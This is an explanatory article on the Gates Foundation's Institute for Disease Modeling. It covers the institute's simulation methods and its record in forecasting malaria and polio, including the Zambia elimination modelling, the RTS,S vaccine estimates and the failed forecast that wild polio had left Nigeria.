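# The Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling and its record in epidemic forecasting

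## The institute, its modelling method and its role in the foundation's decisions

The Institute for Disease Modeling (IDM) is a research group inside the Gates Foundation, the Seattle charity through which Bill Gates is giving away his fortune. Its staff write software that simulates how infections such as malaria, polio, HIV and measles spread, and they use the results to advise the foundation, governments and eradication programmes. Most of their work is on "what if" questions, such as how many cases a vaccination campaign would prevent. A smaller part is forecasting what will happen, or how probable it is, and anyone can check these forecasts afterwards. The institute is harder to judge on its "what if" work, because an answer can be badly wrong without anyone being able to show it.

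### From a malaria project to a part of the foundation

In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates announced their support for eradicating malaria, which means permanently ending its transmission worldwide. The same year Intellectual Ventures, a company that buys and licenses patents, recruited Philip Eckhoff (now Philip Welkhoff) to model the disease. Eckhoff, a Princeton-trained mathematician, had grown up at a hospital in Haiti and had malaria 15 times. By the time Princeton Alumni Weekly profiled him, his team had grown from one person to 37 and also worked on polio, HIV and tuberculosis. In *Gates Foundation hires a new malaria program director* (Cheney, 2018), Gates recalled his reasoning that without modelling nobody would really understand "how you get to zero".

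Gates supported the work through Global Good, a fund within Intellectual Ventures that invented technology for poor countries. In July 2020 IDM left the company and joined the foundation's global health division. *The Gates Foundation leans into disease modeling* (Cheney, 2020) reports that it had nearly 100 staff at the time. Bob Hart, who managed the institute, told Cheney that the decision was Gates's. The move also ended a nuisance Hart described. People, including some at the foundation, had kept asking whether his team meant to patent a cure.

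Welkhoff has directed the Institute for Disease Modeling (IDM) since 2021. Its *Leadership* page lists several deputy directors, including Caroline Buckee for eradication and elimination, Guillaume Chabot-Couture for artificial intelligence and new modelling methods, and Dylan George, who earlier founded the forecasting centre of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. IDM's current staff size is less clear. Lake (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation's $540 million gift to science* that the foundation has been cutting hundreds of jobs while raising its giving to $9 billion for 2026, but did not break the cuts down by department.

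The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which is easily confused with IDM, is a separate research organisation at the University of Washington. Both institutes date from 2007, are based in Seattle and are funded largely by Gates money. IHME's main product is the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates illness and death in about 925 locations. In August 2026 the foundation gave IHME $540 million over ten years, partly to extend that study to nearly 5,000 locations.

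### One simulation, step by step

An agent-based model simulates individual people, each with their own age, contacts and immunity, and draws infections at random. A compartmental model is simpler and tracks only the total numbers of people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. IDM's longest-running agent-based software is EMOD, which *Implementation and applications of EMOD, an individual-based multi-disease modeling platform* (Bershteyn, Gerardin and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail. A health ministry could use such a model to estimate what a vaccination campaign would do in one district.

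The modellers first create a simulated population. The computer tracks each person from birth to death, recording age, sex, place of residence and any other characteristics relevant to the question. The modellers then specify who can infect whom. In the simplest version, infected people add contagion to a pool shared by everyone in their village, and susceptible people catch the infection from it. For a sexually transmitted infection, the modellers replace the pool with a network of relationships that form and dissolve. They also decide how finely to divide the map. An EMOD model of polio in the Nigerian state of Kano had 1,322 separate places because it was used to study the last few chains of transmission, while a model of 16 West African countries had 210.

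At each time step, the software calculates every susceptible person's chance of infection, then uses a random draw to determine whether that person is infected. If a village has 1,000 susceptible people and each has a 0.2% chance of infection per day, an average of two people will catch the infection that day, but there is a 14% chance that nobody will and about a 5% chance that five or more will. A model that tracks only average totals leaves out this random variation, which can decide whether the infection spreads or disappears when an outbreak is just starting or nearly over.

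An infected person then passes through the stages of the disease. EMOD's generic version has four states (susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered), and recovered people can become susceptible again. The versions for particular diseases are more detailed. The HIV version includes each person's count of the immune cells that the virus destroys, and the malaria version adds mosquitoes and parasites.

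The modellers describe the intervention in an EMOD "campaign file", which sets out who receives what, when and where. For example, the file might specify a vaccine for a random 70% of the district's children under five in March. An event inside the simulation can also trigger an intervention. In one malaria study, treating a patient triggered a search for cases in neighbouring households only.

Each run of the simulation gives one possible history of the district, so the modellers repeat it many times with new random draws and report the average and spread of the results. They use the share of runs in which the infection dies out as the model's probability of elimination (the end of transmission in that one area). The accuracy of this probability depends on the assumptions that all the runs share.

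The modellers fit the model to the real district by adjusting its unknown quantities until its output matches past data. They choose values for quantities such as the transmission rate, run the model, compare the simulated cases with the reported ones, allowing for infections that clinics never report, and try again. IDM calls this step calibration, but forecasters use that word for the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The Institute for Disease Modeling's *The mathematics of model calibration* describes a workflow that includes a simple baseline model for comparison and a set of independent data that the modellers use once, at the end, and never for tuning. Calibrating EMOD is slow because one run takes minutes to tens of minutes, there are many quantities to adjust, and randomness makes every comparison less precise.

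To answer the ministry, the modellers run the fitted model many times with the campaign and many times without it. If the runs average 900 cases without the campaign and 300 with it, the campaign prevents 600 cases in the model. The modellers can compare at most one of those averages with a real case count, because the district either gets the campaign or does not. A good fit to past data gives only limited support for the estimate, because the data may not include a campaign like the one under study.

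IDM is fairly frank about the method's weaknesses. Its guide for newcomers, *Agent-based models*, warns that users often experience these models as "black boxes", and that a surprising result may be an insight or a bug. The institute employs professional software testers for this reason, and in 2018 it was running more than 600 automatic tests on EMOD every night. These tests can catch coding errors, but they cannot show whether people in the district mix the way the model assumes.

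### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise much of this in one figure, the reproduction number (R), the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. For a population in which everyone is susceptible, the Institute for Disease Modeling's *Introduction to disease models* gives the formula

$$R_0 = S \times L \times \beta$$

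where $S$ is the number of susceptible people, $L$ the length of an infection and $\beta$ the transmissibility, or the rate at which one infected person infects any one susceptible person. With 10,000 susceptible people, infections that last 10 days and a $\beta$ of 0.00004 a day, $R_0$ is 4.

If a fraction $v$ of the population is immune, each infected person infects $R_0(1-v)$ others on average. That number falls below 1 once $v$ exceeds $1 - 1/R_0$, which is 75% when $R_0$ is 4. If the vaccine works in only 80% of the people who get it, the campaign has to reach about 94% of the population. A district may reach 75% immunity overall and still contain a village with 30%, where each infected person infects 2.8 others and the infection keeps spreading. Such local differences are a large part of the reason for simulating individual people and places.

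### Why a scenario projection cannot be scored like a forecast

*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* makes the distinction most modellers use between forecasts and scenario projections. A forecast is an unconditional statement of what will happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if given assumptions held, usually without an estimate of how likely those assumptions are. The ministry's two averages, 900 and 300, are scenario projections.

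If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should occur. Lower vaccination than expected doesn't excuse a wrong forecast, because a forecast is supposed to allow for it. Projections are harder to test because they assume a scenario that may not occur, as Howerton and Lessler (2025) explain in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*. In an invented example, a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions if 80% of older people accept a vaccine, but only 60% do and hospitals admit 14,000. The projection is 4,000 too low. If hospitals would have admitted 9,000 with 80% uptake, the model was 1,000 too high, and the lower uptake, which Howerton and Lessler call scenario deviation, added 5,000 admissions. But nobody can observe how many people hospitals would have admitted with 80% uptake.

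The two errors can also cancel completely. If the model had projected 14,000 admissions at 80% uptake, its projection would have matched the actual count but been off by 5,000 for the scenario it described. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, an assessment of a project that combined projections from several models, also warns that projections close to events do not necessarily come from a well-calibrated model.

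Howerton and Lessler propose three partial remedies. Evaluators can assess only the scenarios that came close to what happened, but they must decide what counts as close, and the results may not apply to the other scenarios. They can rerun the model with the actual uptake and study its errors across many places, provided the modellers do not use what they have learned since. Or they can use differences between places to estimate what would have happened at 80% uptake, which Howerton and Lessler prefer where a good statistical model of the outcomes is possible. All three methods take much more work than comparing a projection with a case count, and evaluators rarely attempt them.

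### The software in 2026

EMOD is now a legacy product, which the Institute for Disease Modeling describes on its documentation site as "no longer actively maintained", though still available. The institute's *EMOD model documentation* says the developers currently plan no new features, bug fixes or model updates. The only disease-specific versions still available are for malaria and HIV.

IDM's newer work is on two other frameworks, Starsim and LASER. Starsim is for questions that depend on the biology of individual people, such as how one infection affects another in the same body. It covers HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, human papillomavirus, tuberculosis and family planning, and it runs on a laptop. LASER is for questions about spatial spread and eradication, where modellers need millions of simulated people across many connected places and can accept less detail about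 each person. IDM released LASER 1.0 in late 2025. According to the Institute for Disease Modeling's *LASER* page, a measles package is available, while models for polio and cholera are still to come.

Neither framework's main page lists a malaria model, and LASER's general package is for diseases that spread without mosquitoes or other carriers. IDM still directs users to EMOD for planning malaria eradication, the work Intellectual Ventures hired Welkhoff to do.

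### How results reach funding decisions

While IDM was still at Intellectual Ventures, Gates and senior foundation staff attended quarterly reviews, lasting five hours or more, where the modellers presented new findings. Trevor Mundel, the foundation's president of global health, told Cheney that no other meetings went as deeply into the foundation's strategies. The reviews were sometimes uncomfortable because a programme team, the staff who run the foundation's work on a disease, would already have settled on a plan based on one set of assumptions. IDM could change those assumptions in its models and show what a different plan might achieve, which Mundel called "controversial".

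In 2018 the foundation put Welkhoff, until then IDM's director of research, in charge of its malaria programme. He had previously advised on malaria strategy from outside the foundation. Gates told Cheney that he and Welkhoff would work to "shrink the map" of malaria over the following decade. Mundel later named the appointment as one reason for bringing the whole institute into the foundation.

This is good evidence of access but weaker evidence that the models changed what the foundation paid for, since Mundel gave Cheney no example of a plan that IDM's results had overturned. Princeton Alumni Weekly gives a more specific example from Zambia, where malaria organisations used IDM's models to change which drugs they offered and on what schedule, and the time of year when they screened people. The article quotes only Welkhoff, so this is probably his account. In polio, Chabot-Couture has sat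 since 2017 on the working group that advises the World Health Organization's vaccine experts, and IDM modellers presented work on outbreaks to the eradication programme's strategy committee in 2022. That committee publishes no minutes, so outsiders cannot tell what it did with the advice.

IDM's descriptions of itself are more confident. It writes that it helps to "define, shape, and clarify strategic decisions" at the foundation, and says on its *Starsim* page that the software has informed programmes on HIV, tuberculosis and cervical cancer vaccines. These statements may well be true, but "informed" could mean that a model changed a decision or only that it supplied a chart for one already taken.

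### The dispute over independence

Kid Risk, a rival group that also models polio for the partners in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, has publicly objected to the 2020 merger. The Gates Foundation is one of the initiative's core partners. In *Review of Poliovirus Transmission and Economic Modeling to Support Global Polio Eradication* (2024), Kid Risk's Kimberly Thompson and Kamran Badizadegan object that the merger put IDM fully under the control of an influential funder, which "presumably" can now act on internal results without outside peer review. They give no example of this, and they have an interest in the matter because their group competes with IDM for the attention of the same policymakers. But even a well-intentioned funder can act on its own modellers' results before any outside referee has seen the work.

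Ali Mokdad, a professor at IHME, was less critical when Cheney interviewed him. He welcomed the merger because modellers inside the foundation can influence where it invests. He also thought that outside groups could do things that insiders could not, and IHME had published research critical of Gavi, the vaccine alliance that the foundation helped to establish and still funds. IHME also depends on Gates money. Mokdad's example suggests that a grantee can criticise the foundation's favoured projects and keep its funding, though it is still less independent than a group with no tie to the foundation.

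Mundel replied in December 2020 that he did not want IDM to move in "lockstep with program teams just to support what they're currently doing", and that it should keep its spirit of independent exploration. The following year Welkhoff became director of IDM while remaining director of the malaria programme, and the Gates Foundation's *Philip Welkhoff* page lists him in both posts. The person responsible for the malaria plan therefore also heads the institute best placed to find fault with it. That need not corrupt the modelling, since he presumably wants the plan to work, but it removes the separation that made the old quarterly reviews controversial.

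IDM's best defence is its openness. It publishes papers in scientific journals and releases its software and source code for free, so that outside researchers can inspect the assumptions and run the models themselves. They cannot do this for analyses that stay inside the foundation. But at least where IDM has also released the inputs, an outsider could apply one of Howerton and Lessler's remedies, which is to rerun an old projection under the conditions that actually occurred. This would be slow with EMOD, since Bershteyn and colleagues estimate that learning to configure the software often takes weeks or months.

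## Malaria: simulating mosquitoes, parasites and elimination campaigns

EMOD began as a malaria model. Malaria is harder to simulate than measles because the parasite passes back and forth between people and mosquitoes, so modellers have to simulate both hosts, plus the weather that governs mosquito numbers. IDM has used EMOD to study elimination in part of Zambia and to estimate the value of the first malaria vaccine. Field evidence exists on both subjects, but it isn't a clean test of the model in either case.

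### From rainfall to infection

Welkhoff, then named Eckhoff, described the mosquito part of the model in *A malaria transmission-directed model of mosquito life cycle and ecology* (Eckhoff, 2011). The model starts with the water where mosquitoes lay their eggs. Rain creates puddles, which evaporate in heat and dry air. Half of this habitat disappears in about a day in hot, dry weather, and in two to three weeks in more typical tropical conditions. One of the main African species prefers longer-lasting water, such as the edges of ponds, so its numbers peak at a different time of year. Larvae grow faster when it is warm, and typically only 2% to 8% of eggs survive to adulthood.

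An adult female looks for blood every two to four days, and the software uses a tree of probabilities to simulate each attempt. She picks a person or an animal, indoors or outdoors. If the person is under a treated net, it may block or kill her. If she feeds indoors, she may then rest on a sprayed wall and die. The order matters because a mosquito killed by a net never reaches the wall, so simply adding the effects of nets and spraying would overstate their combined effect.

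A mosquito that bites an infectious person may pick up the parasite, but the parasite has to develop inside her before she can pass it on. In Eckhoff's model, mosquitoes infected on the same night form one group, and their parasites develop each day at a rate that depends on temperature. Many simpler models make a fixed share of infected mosquitoes infectious every day, so a few become infectious before the parasite could have finished developing.

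The 2011 paper used a crude model of humans, with constant infectiousness and no immunity. Later versions track the density of parasites in each infected person's blood, and people gain partial immunity through exposure. For the Zambian study, the modellers first ran 50 simulated years without nets or campaigns so that adults would start with the immunity of people who had grown up with malaria. Each intervention acts on a specific step in transmission. Drugs clear parasites from the blood and block new infections for a few weeks, and a vaccine like RTS,S lowers the chance that an infectious bite causes an infection.

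### Why mosquito survival matters more than mosquito numbers

Epidemiologists summarise the mosquito side of transmission as vectorial capacity. This is the number of infectious bites that eventually follow from the mosquitoes that bite one person in one day, if that person infects all of them:

$$V = \frac{m a^2 p^n}{-\ln p}$$

Here $m$ is the number of female mosquitoes per person, $a$ the number of times each one bites a human per day, $p$ the probability that a mosquito survives a day, and $n$ the number of days the parasite needs to develop inside it. The biting rate is squared because a mosquito has to bite twice, once to catch the parasite and once to pass it on. The mosquito's chance of surviving while the parasite develops is $p^n$, and $1/(-\ln p)$ is the average number of days it lives after that.

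Suppose there are 10 mosquitoes per person, each bites a human 0.3 times a day, 90% survive each day, and the parasite needs 10 days to develop. Then $V$ is about 2.98. Removing a tenth of the mosquitoes lowers it by a tenth, to 2.68, but cutting daily survival by a tenth, from 90% to 81%, lowers it by 83%, to 0.52. This is because a mosquito's chance of outliving the parasite's development drops from 35% to 12%, and the survivors have half as long left to bite. The comparison favors insecticides a bit, since a 10% fall in survival requires nearly doubling the daily death rate, but even halving the number of mosquitoes would only halve $V$.

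*Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria* gives the reproduction number as $R_0 = bcV/r$, where $b$ is the chance that an infectious bite infects a person, $c$ the chance that an infectious person infects a biting mosquito, and $r$ the daily rate of recovery. With the values in Eckhoff's simplified model ($b$ = 0.5, $c$ = 0.2 and infections that last 180 days on average), the cut in survival reduces $R_0$ by 83%, from about 54 to about 9, which is still far too high for elimination.

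In Eckhoff's simulations, destroying larval habitat reduced infectious bites roughly in proportion, as the formula implies. Insecticide resistance made nets and spraying much less effective. With 60% of houses sprayed and every mosquito feeding indoors, a mosquito had a 6% chance of surviving three feeds if the spray always killed, and 26% if it killed only 60% of the time. When Eckhoff weakened both nets and spray to that level, many combinations of coverage that had previously eliminated malaria no longer did. He also found that a mosquito species that sometimes bites animals can be harder to control. With 90% of houses sprayed, an infected mosquito that feeds on a cow avoids the insecticide and is more likely to live until the parasite matures.

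### Elimination around Lake Kariba

*Malaria Elimination Campaigns in the Lake Kariba Region of Zambia* (Nikolov, Bever and colleagues, 2016) applied EMOD to an area of about 80,000 people where malaria is intense near the shore and much rarer in the hills. The team, mostly from IDM, grouped households into 115 village-sized clusters and connected them by estimated travel times. They then fitted the larval habitat of two mosquito species in each cluster to infection surveys from 2012 and 2013 and to the seasonal pattern of clinic cases.

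The modellers next simulated different campaigns from 2016 onwards, running each one 100 times. They counted a run as achieving elimination if nobody in the area caught malaria for three years.

| Bed nets after 2015 | Mass drug campaigns after 2015 | Other conditions | Runs reaching elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new mass distribution | Yearly for five years | None | 0% |
| Increase at the historical pace | Yearly for five years, reaching 70% of people | None | 0% |
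| 80% of people every two years | None | None | 87% |
| 80% of people every two years | Yearly, high-burden areas only | None | 94% |
| 80% of people every two years | Yearly, everywhere | None | 99% |
| 80% of people every two years | Yearly, everywhere | Ten times more travel within the area | 0% |
| 80% of people every two years | Yearly, everywhere | Regular infections from outside | 0% |

Nikolov and colleagues concluded that drug campaigns cannot make up for weak mosquito control, and that running them without adequate control wastes money. In the successful scenarios, 75% to 90% of the whole population slept under an effective net every night for nine years, whereas peak coverage of 50% to 80% was never enough.

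The same campaign succeeded in 99% of runs or in none, depending on what the modellers assumed about travel. The zeros in the bottom rows of the table are a worst case, because the modellers deliberately chose high rates of travel and importation. But a planner who saw only the 99% would have thought success was nearly certain, although that figure applies only to an area that no infected visitor ever enters.

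The modellers tested the fitted model on held-back data: infection rates from December 2014 in the eight of twelve clinic areas that had surveys. The model accounted for a little under half of the variation between villages ($r^2$ = 0.46). They considered this reasonable because they had not given the model local details of that year's nets or treatment. The result is modest, and infection rates one year after the fitted data are much easier to predict than elimination by 2030.

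### The drug trial in Southern Province

While IDM was building this model, a large trial was testing mass drug administration in the same part of Zambia. *Impact of Four Rounds of Mass Drug Administration with Dihydroartemisinin–Piperaquine* (Eisele, Bennett and colleagues, 2020) reports the full results. The researchers randomly divided 60 clinic areas, home to about 330,000 people, into three groups of 20. They offered a long-acting drug to everyone in the first group and only to households where someone tested positive in the second. The third group got no mass treatment. They ran four rounds between December 2014 and February 2016. All three groups also received new nets, targeted spraying and many more health workers able to test for and treat malaria.

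Infection among young children fell from 31.3% in 2014 to 4.0% in 2016 across the whole trial. In the worst-affected control areas, it fell from 56% to 5% without any mass treatment. Treating everyone significantly reduced child infections only in areas that had started with less malaria, where it cut the odds of infection by 72%. That estimate is based on only 19 children who tested positive, 5 of 764 with mass treatment and 14 of 726 without. Treating only affected households had no detectable effect anywhere.

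The trial cannot show what caused the general decline, because nets, spraying and health workers arrived at about the same time and there was less rain. Treating two-thirds of the region may also have reduced infections in the control areas, which would hide part of the drugs' benefit.

Nikolov and colleagues published IDM's predictions on 23 November 2016, twelve days before the trial's first results appeared in *Short-term Impact of Mass Drug Administration With Dihydroartemisinin Plus Piperaquine on Malaria* (Eisele, Bennett and colleagues, 2016). By then the trial was over, and two of its researchers had co-written the modelling paper. More importantly, the modellers simulated giving drugs to every area in 2014 and 2015, with no control group, and reported what might happen afterwards. They never stated how much difference the drugs would make in the trial, so there is no forecast to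 compare with its results.

The results are at least compatible with the model's main conclusion that mosquito control has to come first. They fit less well with the suggestion to concentrate drugs in high-burden areas, because the trial found no significant reduction in child infections there. But they don't refute it, because Nikolov and colleagues made that suggestion for places with excellent mosquito control, and only 60% to 65% of young children in the trial slept under a net. Zambia had aimed to eliminate malaria by 2021. In November 2025, a health ministry official was due to speak at a conference session, Management Sciences for Health's *Malaria Eradication in Our Lifetime* (2025), about the country's "journey toward sub-national elimination" through targeted drug campaigns.

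### Four models of one vaccine

RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, protects children only partly and not for long. In its main trial, efficacy against malaria illness in children first vaccinated at 5 to 17 months was 45% over the first 20 months and 16% over the following year. The trial could not show whether the vaccine saved lives, because participants received such good medical care that only 19 of 8,922 died of malaria. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore asked modelling groups to estimate what routine vaccination would achieve over 15 years.

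*Public health impact and cost-effectiveness of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (Penny, Verity and colleagues, 2016) compared EMOD with models from Imperial College London, the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute and GSK, the vaccine's manufacturer. For places where 10% to 65% of children carry the parasite, the median estimate was that four doses would prevent 116,480 cases and 484 deaths per 100,000 fully vaccinated children. Prevented cases can outnumber children because a child may get malaria many times. At $5 a dose, preventing the loss of one year of healthy life would cost $87, which is good value by the usual standards but probably somewhat worse than bed nets.

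The models' central estimates varied widely, from 31,450 to 160,410 cases, 189 to 859 deaths, and $48 to $244 per healthy year. These ranges leave out the uncertainty within each model. The fourth dose had a substantial extra benefit in three models, including EMOD, but almost none in the Swiss one. The groups had agreed beforehand to use the same coverage, treatment and infection levels, so the differences came mostly from how each model represents immunity and the step from infection to illness.

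Sharing these assumptions also means that all four models could be wrong in the same way. They assumed that 90% of children would receive three doses and that malaria transmission would stay constant for 15 years. Because so few children died in the trial, every group also had to estimate deaths from older data on the relation between illness and mortality.

WHO first piloted the vaccine in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi from 2019, partly to resolve a safety question about meningitis that the models left out. It recommended the vaccine for wider use in October 2021, and Gavi agreed to fund it that December. By August 2026 the roll-out was beginning to show measurable results, according to allAfrica's *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress* (2026).

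The pilot's evaluators found 13% fewer deaths, from all causes except injury, among children old enough to have been offered the vaccine. Both the models and the pilot therefore indicate that the vaccine saves lives, which the original trial could not show. The sizes of the reductions are much harder to compare, because the models' median was an 18% reduction in *malaria* deaths, among all children under five over 15 years. If malaria caused, say, a quarter of the deaths in the pilot areas, a 13% fall in all deaths would mean that the vaccine had prevented about half of the malaria deaths. That would suggest the models underestimated the vaccine's effect, but the age groups, periods and actual coverage all differ. The pilot's results cannot be used to check the 15-year totals or the cost figures.

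This is also the clearest case of IDM's malaria modelling being used in a major decision. Penny and colleagues describe the comparison as an important contribution to WHO's assessment, but EMOD was one of four models, and WHO still wanted the pilot. The evidence from Zambia is thinner. Staff of the national malaria programme co-authored the Lake Kariba paper, so they took part in the modelling, but that is not evidence that they changed a budget or a plan because of it. The claim that IDM's work changed drug schedules there seems to be Welkhoff's own.

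### Where the 2040 date came from

In September 2015 Bill Gates and Ray Chambers, the UN's special envoy for malaria, argued that the world could eradicate the disease by 2040. In *From Aspiration to Action*, they write that they worked back from a "theoretical end date of 2040", so the modelling illustrated a route to a date they had already chosen rather than one produced by EMOD. They credit the map of shrinking transmission to the Malaria Atlas Project, a separate research group.

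They also said that annual malaria funding, $2.7 billion in 2013, would have to double between 2015 and 2025 and peak at over $6 billion. They expected foreign aid to grow too slowly for this, so affected countries would have to pay much more. The launch announcement, PR Newswire's *New Report Outlines Vision for Ending Malaria* (2015), listed new tools and the commitment of world leaders as further conditions. It also described the risk of malaria returning after elimination as very low, but in the Lake Kariba simulations, imported infections prevented elimination in every run.

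Other experts were more cautious about dates. Axios' *Malaria eradication may be possible by 2050, some experts say* (2019) reported on a *Lancet* commission that proposed eradication by 2050 and a WHO study that declined to give a timeline. IDM is more directly linked to the 2050 date because one of its researchers was among the commission's authors.

The world is well behind the 2040 path. WHO's *World malaria report 2025* estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with spending of $3.9 billion. Welkhoff (2026), in *What it will take to end malaria*, acknowledges that momentum has stalled and that resistance to drugs and insecticides is spreading. The funding that the Malaria Atlas Project's model depended on never arrived, so the shortfall doesn't show that the model was wrong. Much of the gap could be what Howerton and Lessler call scenario deviation. It is fairer to criticize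 the plan, which relied on money that its authors saw no easy way to raise.

Delivery can fall short even where a programme has money. Namibia had recorded 122,612 cases and 122 deaths in 2026 by early September, and Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that its previous spraying campaign had reached only about 40% of the targeted households, when the recommended level was 85%. A projection that assumed 85% coverage would have been too optimistic there even if it had simulated the mosquitoes perfectly. In Burkina Faso, by contrast, reported deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026), a piece supplied by a charity that works on malaria in the country.

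Funding is now the larger worry. Friends of the Global Fight (2026) notes that the US government still endorses the goal of cutting malaria deaths by 90% between 2015 and 2030, but wants affected countries to take over the lead in financing. In *New Analysis Highlights the Economic Cost of Malaria* (2025), modellers at Management Sciences for Health, a non-profit organisation unconnected with IDM, estimated that severe cuts would lead to nearly one million deaths by 2030, 750,000 of them among children under five, and $83 billion in lost African output. Two advocacy groups released these scenario projections shortly before a major funding round.

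## Polio: estimating hidden transmission and the risks of the oral vaccine

Unlike malaria programmes, polio programmes near the end of their work have almost no cases to count, and they have to decide what that absence means. Wild type 1 poliovirus, one of three types, paralyses only about 1 in 200 infected people who lack immunity. Health workers look for the virus mainly by testing children who suddenly become paralysed, so it can spread for months without anyone noticing.

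Suppose type 1 infects 500 people without immunity in one district. Each has a 99.5% chance of escaping paralysis, so the chance of no paralytic case is $0.995^{500}$, or about 8%. If surveillance finds only half of all paralytic cases, the chance of finding none rises to about 29%. Without any surveillance, the chance is 100%, so a lack of reports is not evidence that the virus is absent. Type 2 is even harder to detect because it paralyses only about 1 in 1,900 people without immunity. After 500 infections, even perfect surveillance would find no cases 77% of the time.

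IDM used Nigeria's surveillance data to forecast which districts would report polio next, and later to estimate whether the wild virus was gone. Unlike most of its malaria work, these forecasts could be checked against what happened.

### Ranking Nigeria's districts

Before 2010, 80 to 90 Nigerian districts might report wild polio within six months. By 2011 the number was much smaller, and the programme wanted to know where to concentrate its staff. *Predictive spatial risk model of poliovirus to aid prioritization and hasten eradication* (Upfill-Brown, Lyons and colleagues, 2014) ranked all 774 districts by expected cases over the next six months. The model first estimates the chance that a district reports any case, and then how many it will have if it does. Its inputs are recent cases in the district and its neighbours, and the share of children immune through vaccination. The modellers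 estimated that share from children whose paralysis was not caused by polio. Investigators had already asked these children's parents about vaccine doses, and the modellers treated the children as a random sample of the district.

The modellers tested the rankings on past periods, using only data from before each one. Over the last three years, the area under the curve (AUC), a standard score for rankings, averaged 0.86 for type 1. This means that a randomly chosen district that went on to report a case had, on average, an 86% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen district that did not. A random ranking would score about 0.5. If 20 of the 774 districts reported cases, at a score of 0.86 an average of about 106 unaffected districts would rank above each of them. The ranking was still useful for deciding where to send people, because the top 200 districts typically contained 85% to 90%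 of future cases.

But a simpler model that used only each district's population and past pattern of cases also scored 0.86, so the data on immunity and recent cases did not improve the average score. Both models did very badly in 2009, when type 1 flared up in southern districts with no earlier cases in the data.

The Nigerian programme used the rankings. In June 2012 WHO began expanding its staff there from 744 to more than 2,900, and Upfill-Brown and colleagues write that the analysis played a "critical role" in deciding where the new staff went. Officials also used it to choose districts for visits to political and religious leaders. Several of the paper's authors worked for Nigeria's polio programme, so this is better evidence of influence than IDM has for malaria in Zambia. But a ranking based on old cases would have identified the affected districts about as well, so this is not good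 evidence that the complicated model was worth building. Acting on a ranking also makes its accuracy harder to judge, because the forecast looks wrong if extra staff prevent an outbreak in a top-ranked district.

### The forecast that wild polio had left Nigeria

Nigeria's last known case of wild type 1 began on 24 July 2014. The usual rule is to wait three years without a case before declaring elimination, but intensive vaccination is expensive and hard to sustain for that long. Famulare (2015), in *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, tried to work out how soon one could be confident. His model is far simpler than EMOD, and its core is one equation:

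$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (\lambda - \mu)N$$

Here $N$ is the number of infected people, $\lambda$ the rate at which each of them infects others, and $\mu$ the rate at which infections end. The reproduction number, R, is $\lambda/\mu$. Famulare took the growth rate, $\lambda - \mu$, directly from past case counts, without modeling vaccination, travel or age. If cases halve from one quarter to the next, for example, the growth rate is $4\ln(0.5)$, or about −2.8 a year. With infections that last two weeks, $\mu$ is 26 a year and R is about 0.89. Nigeria's data for 2004 to 2014 gave an average R of 0.99, with no clear trend.

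Each simulation began at the last known case. Famulare set the initial number of infections so that the typical wait for another case matched the last observed gap of 58 days. That is about 27 infected people if infections last two weeks. The simulation drew a new growth rate for each three-month period and added infections one at a time until either the virus died out or somebody became paralysed. To get the probability of elimination on a given date, Famulare excluded the runs that had produced a case by then. If the virus had died out in 84 of every 100 remaining runs, the probability was 84%.

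The method rests on four premises:

- Elimination depends only on the last few hundred to few thousand infections in a much larger population.
- One new case is enough to show that elimination has not happened.
- It does not matter where the infected people are, because surveillance finds cases everywhere in proportion to its overall sensitivity.
- The last pockets of infection behave like the places that produced cases in the past.

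Famulare estimated an 84% probability that wild type 1 had gone from Nigeria by 31 March 2015, assuming perfect surveillance and an R slightly below 1. He also tried more pessimistic assumptions, with R at exactly 1, which allows the longest silent spread, and surveillance that detects only half of all cases. Even then, the probability would reach 93% by the end of 2015 if no case appeared. He concluded that it would be reasonable to consider Africa free of wild polio at that point.

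IDM got a similar answer from EMOD. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* (McCarthy, Chabot-Couture and Shuaib, 2016) estimated a 91% probability that the virus was gone from Kano by October 2015. The fit was a bit forced, because the model matched past data only if 1 in 1,200 infections caused paralysis. To bring that rate back to 1 in 200, the modellers cut the simulated population of young children to about 284,000, although the census had counted 1.8 million. WHO had taken Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015.

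### Four cases in Borno

In August and September 2016 Nigeria reported four children with wild type 1 polio in Borno, a north-eastern state where insurgents held much of the countryside. The viruses were only distantly related to any known sample. IDM's papers date the closest relative to 2011, while *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) dates it to 2013. Either date means that the virus had been in Nigeria all along and that Famulare's forecast was wrong.

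The premise about location did not hold. Nnadi and colleagues report that no polio work took place in insurgent-held areas. About 468,800 children under five were living there without health services by 2016, according to *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Adamu, Archer and colleagues, 2019). Health workers found the four cases only after military operations had freed families to travel to camps. Famulare's pessimistic scenario did not cover this situation, because it gave every paralytic case in the country the same 50% chance of detection. Surveillance can detect 95% of a country's cases and still detect none in one region. The virus is also most likely to survive in that region, because vaccinators can't get in either.

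The premise that the last pockets of transmission resemble earlier ones was probably false too. Famulare calculated growth rates from reported cases, which left out places that reported nothing. Two of the four children in Borno had never received any polio vaccine, and the other two had not completed the course. The remaining two premises look sound.

IDM had enough information in 2014 to see the problem. Upfill-Brown and colleagues had warned that their analysis did not account for the effect of insecurity on detection in Borno and some other states. Their model had also put Borno among the areas most likely to report a case in late 2013. Famulare's model did not include geography, so it could not use either fact.

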